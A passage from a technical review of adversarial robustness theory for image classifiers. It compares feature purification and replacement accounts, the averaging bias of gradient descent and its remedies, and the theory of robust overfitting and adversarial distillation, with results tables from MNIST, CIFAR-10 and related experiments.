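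They then trained networks both ways and measured their accuracy on each set. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The l-infinity radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust set | Accuracy on robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
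| MNIST, adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust set and raised it on the robust set, as Li and Li predicted. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the non-robust set fell by 81 percentage points, almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the robust set rose by less than 7 points.

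The clean-trained networks also did much better on the robust sets than we would expect from the theorem, in which clean training leaves the strong coefficient close to its random starting size. They classified between 45% and 65% of the robust images correctly, so they had already learned much of what the robust sets contain.

The way the sets were made is also somewhat circular. The non-robust set consists of images that a clean-trained network responds to as it does to real ones, so it is unsurprising that another clean-trained network classifies them well. The result also does not rule out purification, because images made to match a clean-trained network's responses could contain dense mixtures that a purified network would no longer respond to.

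A second experiment on CIFAR-10 has the same ambiguity. Li and Li perturbed images so that a reference network represented them much like an image from a chosen target class, then tested these perturbations on other networks. With a clean-trained reference, the perturbations made clean-trained networks predict the target class in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. With an adversarially trained reference, the rate was between 1% and 11%. Attacks on clean-trained networks therefore seem to exploit something that these networks share and adversarially trained networks mostly lack, but the shared property could be either weak features or dense mixtures.

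### Experiments with planted features

Artificial data avoids the circularity because the experimenter decides which features are strong. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Thirty features were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. Elimadi trained one network on only clean inputs and the other on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs.

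Elimadi's results are direct evidence that adversarial training can eliminate features that clean training keeps. A feature counted as dropped if the network's weights for it had a length below 0.01. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The clean-trained network kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

Elimadi's experiment is weaker evidence about image classifiers. The networks had no classes to predict. They were trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, and losing a weak feature adds little to that error. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a weak one, so its squared error can be 900 times as large. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from a range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than clean training.

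The experiment also does not test the other half of Li and Li's account, in which clean training learns weak features over strong ones. Their criterion compares the sums of the features' cubed sizes, which are 70 × 0.2³, or about 0.6, for the weak features and 30 × 6³, or 6,480, for the strong ones. By that criterion, the network should learn the strong features over the weak ones even without an attack.

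Every image in the patch model contains a strong feature that the network can learn, so the network can give up the weak ones without losing accuracy. Some real images, however, may lack a strong feature that a given network can use. For each of several architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 with various robust methods and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified at peak robust accuracy. They found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small architecture, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

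### Purification against replacement

*Feature Purification* argues that under adversarial training, the network will "neither learn new, robust features nor remove existing, non-robust features". Li and Li instead argue that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. Both accounts rest on proofs, which do not contradict each other because they start from different assumptions.

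The fragile component differs between the data models. In sparse coding, it is the dense mixture in each filter. All the features matter to the label in similar ways, and no class has a weak feature that could replace its strong ones. In the patch model, the fragile component is the weak feature, which is enough for perfect clean accuracy, so a network can learn it and almost ignore the strong one.

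The purification proof begins adversarial training from a clean-trained network, while Li and Li begin from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li chose a clean-trained network in *Feature Purification* because two networks trained separately from random weights may learn the same features in different neurons, which makes it hard to tell what adversarial training changed. They expect that a network trained adversarially from random weights would not learn dense mixtures in the first place.

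In the experiments, the initial weights made little difference to accuracy. Against l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 45.7% robust accuracy starting from random weights and 46.0% starting from clean-trained weights. Its clean accuracies were 71.6% and 73.7%, respectively. However, networks with similar accuracy can still have different features.

In the patch model, the effect of adversarial training could depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose a filter has already learned a large weak feature before the attacks begin. At radius 1.2, the attack turns a weak patch of size 1 into one of size −0.2. The filter's response to the patch is then zero, so the patch no longer changes the filter. B stops growing, but these patches don't shrink it. Li and Li's theorem therefore shows that adversarial training can prevent a network from fully learning weak features, but not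 that it would remove them from a clean-trained network. In the sparse coding model, adversarial training can remove the mixture because the mixture shares a neuron with a strong feature, and the strong feature keeps that neuron active while the attack reverses the mixture.

Part of the disagreement is over what "feature" means. In *Feature Purification*, a feature is a neuron's whole weight vector. In the patch model, it is a direction in the input, so removing a dense mixture would count as suppressing a non-robust feature.

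Even with a shared definition of strong features, the purification and replacement accounts disagree about how much of these features a network has learned by the end of clean training. In the purification account, the network has already learned most of them, so adversarial training adds little. In the replacement account, they are still close to their random starting size, and adversarial training has to strengthen them. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results fit purification better on this point, because the clean-trained networks already scored above 60% on the robust sets and gained only 7 and 12 points from adversarial training. The gain on MNIST was 25 points, which makes replacement more plausible there than on the other two datasets.

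Comparing a network's weights before and after adversarial training would also help show whether its filters switched features. As rough benchmarks, *Feature Purification* gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two sets of weights for most neurons, and at most 0.2 between either set and the random initialization. If a filter switched from a weak feature to a perpendicular strong one, the similarity between its old and new weights would be close to zero.

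The high similarities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in a ResNet-34 favour purification, but their procedure made large changes less likely. To study one layer, they froze all the layers below it at weights from earlier adversarial training. They also stopped the final round of adversarial training once the network matched its earlier accuracy, because longer training might change individual neurons too much or even make them swap places. A fairer test would train all the layers for longer and match up neurons that had swapped places.

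A more decisive experiment would plant strong and weak features in images, train a classifier on them without adversarial training, and then remove the classifier's fragile directions by hand. If purification is right, the classifier should become much more robust and keep most of its clean accuracy, because it has already learned the strong features. Its clean accuracy should collapse if replacement is right.

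## How gradient descent averages features, and ways to separate them without adversarial examples

In a third account, the network is fragile because each neuron learns an average of many features, and an adversary can change all of them slightly at once. This account does not involve dense mixtures or weak features. Every feature is large, and no small perturbation can erase one.

### Training favours small weights

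Suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly and training continues. Larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. For two-layer ReLU networks, the final direction must satisfy the first-order conditions of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ contains all the weights and thresholds. Training therefore favours networks that reach a given output with small weights. The result holds for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

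*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that this bias can work against robustness. Its simplest example has d training points, half in each class, each of length √d along its own coordinate axis. One network has a separate neuron for each point xⱼ, ReLU(2⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d − 1), which outputs 1 on that point and 0 on the other training points. If d is 10,000, no perturbation of a training point shorter than 50 changes this network's prediction.

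Halving the weights and removing the thresholds turns each neuron into ReLU(⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d). The outputs on the training points stay the same and the weights are smaller, so the training bias favours this network. But every training point now lies exactly on the boundary where all the other neurons switch on. An adversary can therefore activate the 5,000 neurons of the opposite class together and flip the prediction with a perturbation of length 2.8.

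The general theorem covers n nearly perpendicular training points in d dimensions, where n is less than d. Once gradient flow converges, a perturbation of order √(d/n) can fool the network on every training point, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The theorem does not cover new data. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points, a single small perturbation still flipped the network's predictions on at least 92% of them. Widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons gave almost the same result.

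*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. The k cluster centres, μ₁ to μ_k, each have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each image is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise. For example, if the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, each digit could be a cluster.

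Gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new images well when there are at least k·ln²d training examples, or about 8,500 for d = 10,000 and k = 100. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips almost all of that network's predictions. Another two-layer network, with one neuron per cluster, resists every perturbation of size up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training image would be more robust than the trained network.

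The harmful perturbation points along the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. As in the other two accounts, this direction depends only on the data, so the perturbation transfers between networks.

### Each neuron learns an average

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that the neurons of these fragile networks point along the average centre of a class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for gradient descent with small random starting weights, exactly perpendicular centres and a fixed output layer. After training, every filter of a class is close to

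w = λ·Σⱼ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all the clusters of that class and λ is the same for every filter.

The plain ReLU causes the averaging, because its slope is 1 for any positive input. A randomly initialised filter starts out active on some images from every cluster. The first update is much larger than the starting weights and makes the filter respond to all the training images of its class. From then on, each cluster adds about the same amount to the filter at every step, so the filter does not specialise in any one cluster. If the network fits one cluster less well than the others, the same balancing as in Kou and colleagues' proof soon removes the difference.

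The theorem requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions and k⁷ training images, where k is the number of clusters. For 100 clusters, that is on the order of 10²⁰ dimensions and 10¹⁴ images. Averaging also appeared in a much smaller simulation, with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 images. Averaging persisted with 50,000 images and with centres of unequal length, but it depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. A network that avoids averaging because it started from large weights is not necessarily robust, since Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting weights.

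### Why an average breaks sooner

Take d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class. Each centre is 100 long. The averaging network is

f(x) = ReLU(⟨Σ₊μⱼ, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨Σ₋μⱼ, x⟩),

where the two sums run over the positive and negative clusters. For an image at the centre of a positive cluster, the first neuron gives 10,000 and the second gives 0.

An adversary subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative one. The first neuron loses 50 × 1% × 10,000 = 5,000 and the second gains 5,000, so the image is on the decision boundary. The perturbation consists of 100 perpendicular pieces of length 1, so its length is only √100 = 10. In general, the length is √(d/k).

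Suppose instead that each cluster has its own neuron, ReLU(⟨μⱼ, x⟩ − d/2). The same perturbation changes each inner product by 100, far too little to cross a threshold of 5,000. The adversary needs a perturbation of length 50, aimed at one neuron, to change that neuron's inner product by 5,000. Separate neurons can therefore withstand perturbations of order √d, or 100 up to constants.

The table gives the length needed to reach the decision boundary in this example, ignoring noise.

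| Two-layer network | Length needed |
|---|---|
| Averaged filters | 10 |
| Separate filters, plain ReLU, no thresholds | 14 |
| Separate filters, ReLU with thresholds of d/2 | 50 |
| Separate filters, squared or cubed ReLU | 71 |

No classifier can withstand perturbations much larger than 71, because the centres of opposite classes are 141 apart. Min and Vidal (2025) prove this limit for the cluster model in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*.

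Separating the filters raises the length only from 10 to 14 if nothing suppresses their small responses. An effective remedy has to do both.

### Finer labels

Li and colleagues remedy this by labeling each training image with its cluster instead of its class. The network has a group of filters for each of the k clusters and learns to identify which cluster an image belongs to. A softmax function turns the k cluster scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class whose clusters have the larger total probability.

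A filter that responds to two clusters of the same class causes errors under cluster labels but not under class labels, so gradient descent corrects it only when the network is trained on cluster labels. Li and colleagues prove that each filter then aligns with a single cluster centre. The softmax suppresses small responses, much as a threshold would, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d.

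Finer labels alone do not guarantee this result. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly but whose filters still contain the sum of their class's centres, and it fails against perturbations of order √(d/k). Gradient descent does not find this network. The same training bias that produces a fragile network with class labels produces a robust one with cluster labels.

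The explicit constants in the proofs are too loose to separate the two networks in the worked example. For balanced classes, the attack in the averaging proof has length 4√(d/k), which is 40 in the example, while the proof for finer labels guarantees robustness only up to length √d/10, which is 10. The bounds separate the networks only if there are more than 1,600 clusters.

To test the remedy on real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one with all ten labels and one with only two (even or odd for MNIST, two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10). They then measured both networks' accuracy on the two-label task under PGD attacks. The network trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy as the attack radius grew, on both datasets and for both l2 and l-infinity attacks. They reported these results as curves, without exact figures.

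The experiments may understate the benefit, because Li and colleagues combined the ten outputs by adding raw scores, not probabilities. This omits the softmax, which suppresses small responses in the theorem. By the same rough calculation as in the table, adding the raw scores of separate filters would raise the required length in their ten-cluster simulation from about 18 to 23. The best possible length is 39.

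Adversarial training on the simulated clusters partly separated the filters and greatly improved robustness, though finer labels did slightly better at both. In this account, adversarial training splits features that clean training had averaged. The experiment covers only data built to have this cluster structure.

Ten labels are clearly not enough to make an image network robust at the usual radius, since CIFAR-10 networks normally train on all ten and still have almost no robust accuracy after clean training. Labels for subtypes or parts of objects might help more. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling object parts improved robustness, but such labels take human effort, and someone has to know which features are relevant.

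### A polynomial activation

Min and Vidal's remedy keeps the class labels and changes the activation. In their 2024 paper they replace the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU,

ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an image of length 1, it equals the ordinary ReLU's output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the image and the filter, so a filter responds much less to images it only partly matches.

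This changes which features the filters learn. Early in training, each cluster of a filter's class pulls the filter towards the cluster's centre with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1), where cos is the cosine between the filter and that centre. Suppose the cosine is 0.3 for one centre and 0.1 for another. With p = 1, both pull equally, and the filter turns towards their average. With p = 3, the first pulls nine times as hard, so the filter turns mostly towards that centre and the early lead grows, as it does between signal and noise.

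The activation also protects the trained network. If an adversary adds 1% of another cluster's centre, that cluster's neuron responds with 0.01³, or one millionth, of its full strength. But if p is too large, the response and the gradient become almost zero for nearly every image.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved part of this account and conjectured the rest. Their 2025 paper proves that gradient flow with p greater than 2 reaches a nearly optimally robust network without adversarial examples. The proof assumes tight clusters with equal numbers of training images, small starting weights and squared-error loss. In their simulations with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible. A four-layer ReLU network was fragile despite its extra depth, as was a network with tanh activation.

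Gradient flow proofs do not show how long ordinary training would take. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary in this setting, but the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. Their result does not cover polynomial ReLUs, but it shows that a guarantee about the limit can be of little practical use.

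On MNIST, Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to recognise the ten digits, without adversarial examples.

| Attack on MNIST | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, radius 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, radius 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2, radius 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, radius 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

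These are large gains with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they still fall well short of adversarial training. Li and Li's adversarially trained MNIST network, which had a different architecture, kept 94.4% accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.3.

The table is also weak evidence that separating clusters caused the improvement. The labels already distinguish the ten digits, so the task has no obvious hidden clusters to separate. Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, where the digits could serve as clusters. Robustness again rose with p, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's outputs varied in more directions, which Min and Vidal suggest may explain the gain.

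The test with the largest network used a fixed ResNet-152 to extract features from photographs of 256 kinds of object, grouped arbitrarily into ten classes. A two-layer classifier trained on these features became more accurate and more robust as p increased. Only the classifier used polynomial ReLUs, so the test does not show how a deep network that used them throughout would behave.

### How far the cluster model carries

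In this model, fragility comes from the bias of gradient training. A robust network also fits the same data, and ordinary training finds it when the labels or the activation function is changed. This kind of fragility can therefore be reduced without adversarial examples.

With k clusters, the best classifier can withstand perturbations √(k/2) times as large as the averaging network can, which is about 7 times for 100 clusters but only 2.2 times for 10. Averaging can therefore explain extreme fragility only if each class contains many distinct features.

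Each image in the model also contains exactly one feature, and the features barely overlap. Frei and colleagues allow some overlap, but in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres and noise of length about 1, their explicit condition permits at most 26 clusters. More overlap might make averaging harder to avoid. For a related regression problem, *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, 2025) proves that once features overlap by more than a certain amount, the averaging solution changes from a saddle point, which training can leave, into a minimum, where training can get stuck.

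Real images fit the cluster model best after a trained network has processed them. Li and colleagues found nearly separate clusters in the outputs of CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions. A small classifier trained on these outputs learned averages of features when the data had two labels, and separate features when it had ten. But an adversary changes pixels, and a tiny change in the pixels may change CLIP's output a lot. If the change moves the image from one cluster to another, a classifier that separates the clusters well offers little protection.

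## When adversarial training memorises noise

Purification, replacement and the separation of averaged features are all ways adversarial training can give a network features that resist attacks on new images. In practice, much of the robustness a network gains on its training images does not carry over to new ones. Some theorists explain this by showing that adversarial training can make a network memorise noise, even on data where clean training would not.

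### Robust overfitting

Deep networks can usually be trained on clean images for as long as we like without harming test accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, lowering the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training while the loss on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

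The same thing happened on three other datasets. The radii were 4/255 (l-infinity) and 76/255 (l2) for ImageNet, and 8/255 (l-infinity) and 128/255 (l2) for the others.

| Robust test accuracy | l-infinity, best | l-infinity, final | l2, best | l2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
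| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Stopping at the best point was enough to match most methods proposed since Mądry and colleagues' work. One of these, TRADES, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%. They chose the stopping points using the test images, which slightly inflates the best scores.

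No other single remedy clearly beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images. Adding unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy at some points in training, but the accuracy varied greatly from one point to the next.

Later training methods can avoid most of the late fall in robust test accuracy, but a large gap between training and test images remains. In experiments from 2026, Lee and Chung found that plain adversarial training still overfitted, but that with a suitable second network as a teacher, robust test accuracy fell only about half a percentage point from its peak. Robust accuracy was still 28 points higher on training images than on test images.

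### A clean classifier with memorised neighbourhoods

Clean accuracy falls much less than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network can classify more than 80% of clean test images correctly but only about 50% of attacked ones. A network that had learned only the noise in its training images would classify both kinds poorly.

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier with this combination of strengths and weaknesses. It starts from an ordinary classifier, f_clean, which is accurate but not robust, and adds a small memorised ball around each training image:

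- if x is within the perturbation radius ε of a training image xᵢ, output that image's label yᵢ;
- otherwise, output f_clean(x).

Images of opposite classes are assumed to be more than 2ε apart, so the ε-balls around training images with different labels never overlap. The classifier can therefore memorise the label of each ball and get every training image right under every allowed perturbation. A typical new image lies outside all the balls, where the classifier uses f_clean and is usually correct. But an adversary can fool f_clean on that image, because no memorised ball surrounds it.

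A ReLU network can memorise the balls with fairly few extra weights. For each training image, it needs about D weights to compute the distance from x to that image, where D is the number of input values. Two more neurons use the distance to indicate approximately whether x is inside the ball around that image. With N training images, this adds about N·D weights to those in f_clean, up to logarithmic factors.

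CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so N·D is about 154 million. WideResNet-34-10, a standard network for robustness research, has about 46 million weights, yet it reached 99.6% accuracy on attacked training images in Li and Li's experiments. Real networks must therefore fit these images with fewer weights than the construction uses.

A classifier that is robust on new images can need far more weights than one that memorises the training data. Li and Li prove that for some data satisfying their assumptions, every ReLU network needs a number of weights exponential in D to be robust on new images. This is a worst-case result, and photographs may be much easier. The comparison also covers only what networks can represent, so it doesn't establish that training leads to the memorising solution.

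Li and Li's experiments with networks of different sizes are consistent with the idea that fitting attacked images takes extra capacity. Making a WideResNet-34 up to ten times wider raised its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images from 64.2% to 79.8%, 97.4% and then 99.6%. On MNIST, small networks that could learn from clean images gave every image the same label after adversarial training, while a network about twelve times the original size reached 99.3% on attacked training images. But learning robust features could also require a larger network, so these results are weak evidence for memorised balls in particular.

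### Three stages of training

To show how gradient descent could reach such a solution, Li and Li return to the patch model and the kind of two-layer network used in the analysis of clean training. Each image has one signal patch and one or more noise patches, and the signal is longer than a noise patch.

The adversary can change only the signal patch, and only along the signal's direction, but the attack radius is almost equal to the signal's length. An attack therefore leaves about 1/√d of the signal, or less by a logarithmic factor, where d is the count of numbers in each patch. When d is 10,000, this is at most about 1%. The training loss combines clean and attacked images.

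Training then goes through three stages:

1. The filters learn the signal, mainly from the clean images, until the network classifies clean images correctly.
2. Signal learning stalls. The clean images no longer contribute much to the gradient, because the network already fits them. The attacked images still have a high loss, but their signal patches are nearly empty. With q = 3, a signal patch that is 1% as long contributes about a millionth as much to the filter's growth along the signal.
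3. The filters memorise noise. The attack leaves the noise patches intact, so they are the only effective way to reduce the remaining loss. Their inner products with the filters grow until the network classifies every attacked training image through its own noise.

With q = 3, the noise takes about N·SNR³ times as long to learn as the signal. The same quantity determines the outcome of clean training. Here it is large, so the model learns the signal first. Clean training would leave the noise almost unlearned, but in adversarial training the attacked images keep the loss high long enough for the model to learn the noise too.

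By the theorem, the final network has almost no error on clean test images or attacked training images, but its robust test error is at least about one half. The network uses the signal to classify clean images and memorised noise to classify attacked training images. It fails on many attacked test images because they contain neither a usable signal nor the noise it memorised.

The network learns the signal from the clean images in the loss. The theorem requires these images to have some weight, so it doesn't cover Mądry and colleagues' original recipe, which trains only on attacked images.

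The result is informative only for an adversary confined to the signal patch. A filter pointing along μ would succeed against that adversary. But suppose the adversary can change every patch, and one image has the signal μ in its first patch while another has −μ in its second. The point halfway between them is only about 0.71‖μ‖ from each, well within the radius, so no classifier can be robust on both.

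Li and Li also simulated the model with 20 training images. The network classified all of them correctly, with and without attacks. On new images, it had 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy. However, they set the attack radius equal to the signal's length, so the adversary could erase the signal and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The simulation supports the claim that a network can fit attacked training images while keeping its clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that training failed to find a robust solution that existed.

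### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung trace robust overfitting to CIFAR-10 training images they call robustly unlearnable for a given architecture. These are the images that all 60 of their networks with that architecture misclassified, even before overfitting began. The 60 networks cover six robust training methods, with ten random starts for each.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of training set | Images that all 60 networks classified correctly |
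|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

The number of unlearnable images falls sharply as networks get larger, so most of these images can't simply be mislabelled or corrupted. Lee and Chung argue that the images contain robust features that only larger networks can represent. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100.

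They build this limitation into a patch model with two robust features, u and v. Each training image contains one of them in its signal patch. The filters are always perpendicular to v, so the network cannot respond to the signal in images that contain v. The training attack changes only the signal patch, as in Li and Li's model.

If every training image contains u, adversarial training learns u, the noise coefficients stay small and the robust test error approaches zero. If a few training images contain v, which the network cannot learn, it still learns u, but its robust test error is at least about one half. All the test images contain u, so the unlearnable training images make the network less robust even on images whose feature it has learned. In the theorem, the number of unlearnable images is between a constant and roughly log d, which is a far smaller share of the training set than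 Lee and Chung found in CIFAR-10.

Once the network has learned u, images containing u have a low loss and hardly affect the filters. Images containing v still have a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorising their noise patches.

An adversary can exploit the memorised noise. Suppose a filter responds with 1 to a memorised noise patch whose entries have standard deviation σ. The adversary can take a new image and shift each entry in one of its noise patches by ε, with the sign opposite to that of the matching entry in the memorised patch. This changes the filter's response by about −0.8ε/σ. The theorem requires ε to be larger than σ. If ε is 2σ, the change is −1.6, and the cubic activation turns it into about −4, enough to outweigh a signal response of 1.

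This account fits the timing of robust overfitting better than Li and Li's three stages do. In this account, the network learns a useful robust feature first and memorises noise later, so its robust test accuracy can rise before it falls. In Li and Li's model, the attack leaves so little of the signal that robust test accuracy may never rise much.

### Confident and uncertain teachers

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to match a robust teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student, contrary to what many researchers expected. Lee and Chung offer a theoretical explanation.

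For a single image, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output is the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the student learns almost exactly as it would from an ordinary label. If the student and teacher both give it a probability of one half, the derivative is zero.

A teacher that can use both u and v is confident about images containing v, so the student has to memorise their noise to match it. A teacher that cannot use v gives these images a probability of one half, which creates almost no pressure for the student to fit them. Lee and Chung prove that with this second teacher, the student's noise coefficients stay small and the student becomes robust. The guarantee holds for a limited number of training steps, but for longer than a confident teacher would take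 to cause memorisation.

To test this on real images, they trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. With ordinary adversarial training or a confident teacher, robust test accuracy fell as the unlearnable share grew, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Accuracy on attacked training images stayed below 100%, as expected if the student had not fitted some of the unlearnable images.

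They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Entropy measures how evenly a teacher spreads its probability over the classes. With ten classes, it ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to about 2.3 (an even spread).

| Average over five distillation methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
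| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall from peak robust accuracy, in points | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy, in points | 53.2 | 28.1 |

The confident teacher was a large network trained with 100 million generated images. Extra data can therefore make a teacher more robust without protecting its student from overfitting. Across a wider set of public robust networks, a student's robust accuracy was negatively correlated with its teacher's robust accuracy and strongly positively correlated with the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images.

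These comparisons support the theory, but they don't isolate its mechanism. The two teachers differ in many ways, and a teacher that is uncertain about unlearnable images may be less confident about all images. Softer labels in general could then explain some of the benefit. A cleaner test would use a single teacher and soften its probabilities only on the unlearnable images, then only on an equal number of learnable ones.

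### When overfitting is harmless

Other researchers have proved that a network can fit attacked training images perfectly, including those with wrong labels, and still be robust on new images. Most of these proofs use data of the form x = yμ + ξ, where the signal and noise are added together instead of occupying separate patches.

A linear example shows why the radius matters. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 100 correctly labelled images of 10,000 numbers each, with a signal μ of length 5 and noise of standard deviation 1 in each number. Gradient descent moves the weights roughly along the sum of yᵢxᵢ, where each image xᵢ is multiplied by its label yᵢ. This sum contains 100μ, which has length 500, and the sum of 100 noise vectors, which has length about 1,000.

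A new image is on average 2.2 from the resulting decision boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. A training image is about 11 away, because its own noise is part of the weights. The table compares this classifier's accuracies under l2 attacks with those of the best linear classifier, which points along μ.

| Perturbation radius | Training images | New images | New images, best linear classifier |
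|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59.3% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 3.9% | 84.1% |

At a perturbation radius of 0.5, the memorised noise does little harm. At a radius of 4, the same classifier has perfect accuracy on attacked training images and high clean accuracy, but almost no robust accuracy on new images. Li and Li set out to explain this pattern. Adversarial training would make little difference here, because for a linear classifier and l2 perturbations it favours the same direction as clean training.

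Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that overfitting can be harmless in adversarially trained linear classifiers. As the dimension d grows, the robust test error approaches the share of wrong labels, the lowest value possible. This requires the signal's length to grow faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d, and the attack radius to stay below a constant, so the attack becomes negligible compared with the signal. In simulations with 50 training images and 10% wrong labels, the robust error fell towards 10% when the signal's length was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but eventually rose with dimension when the length was d^0.2.

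Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) object in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that Chen and colleagues did not prove that their classifier fits the attacked training images, so their result might not involve overfitting. Wang and colleagues prove that two-layer networks, including those with ordinary ReLUs, fit every attacked training image, even those with wrong labels, for any attack radius up to the signal's length. The networks' clean test error approaches the share of wrong labels when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d, the same condition as in Kou and colleagues' theorem for clean training.

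Their guarantee for robust test error covers a narrower range of radii, because it requires ε/‖μ‖ to be below a constant times √(n‖μ‖²/d), which is 0.5 in the linear example. Since the theorem also requires d to be much larger than n‖μ‖², the radius can be only a small fraction of the signal's length. For larger radii, the theorem still guarantees a perfect fit to attacked training images and good clean accuracy, but not robustness on new images. The theorem is therefore compatible with Li and Li's result.

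In simulations with a perturbation radius of a tenth of the signal's length and 10% wrong labels, Wang and colleagues' networks reached zero robust training error, while their robust test error approached 10%. A higher dimension, a weaker signal or a larger radius raised the robust test error.

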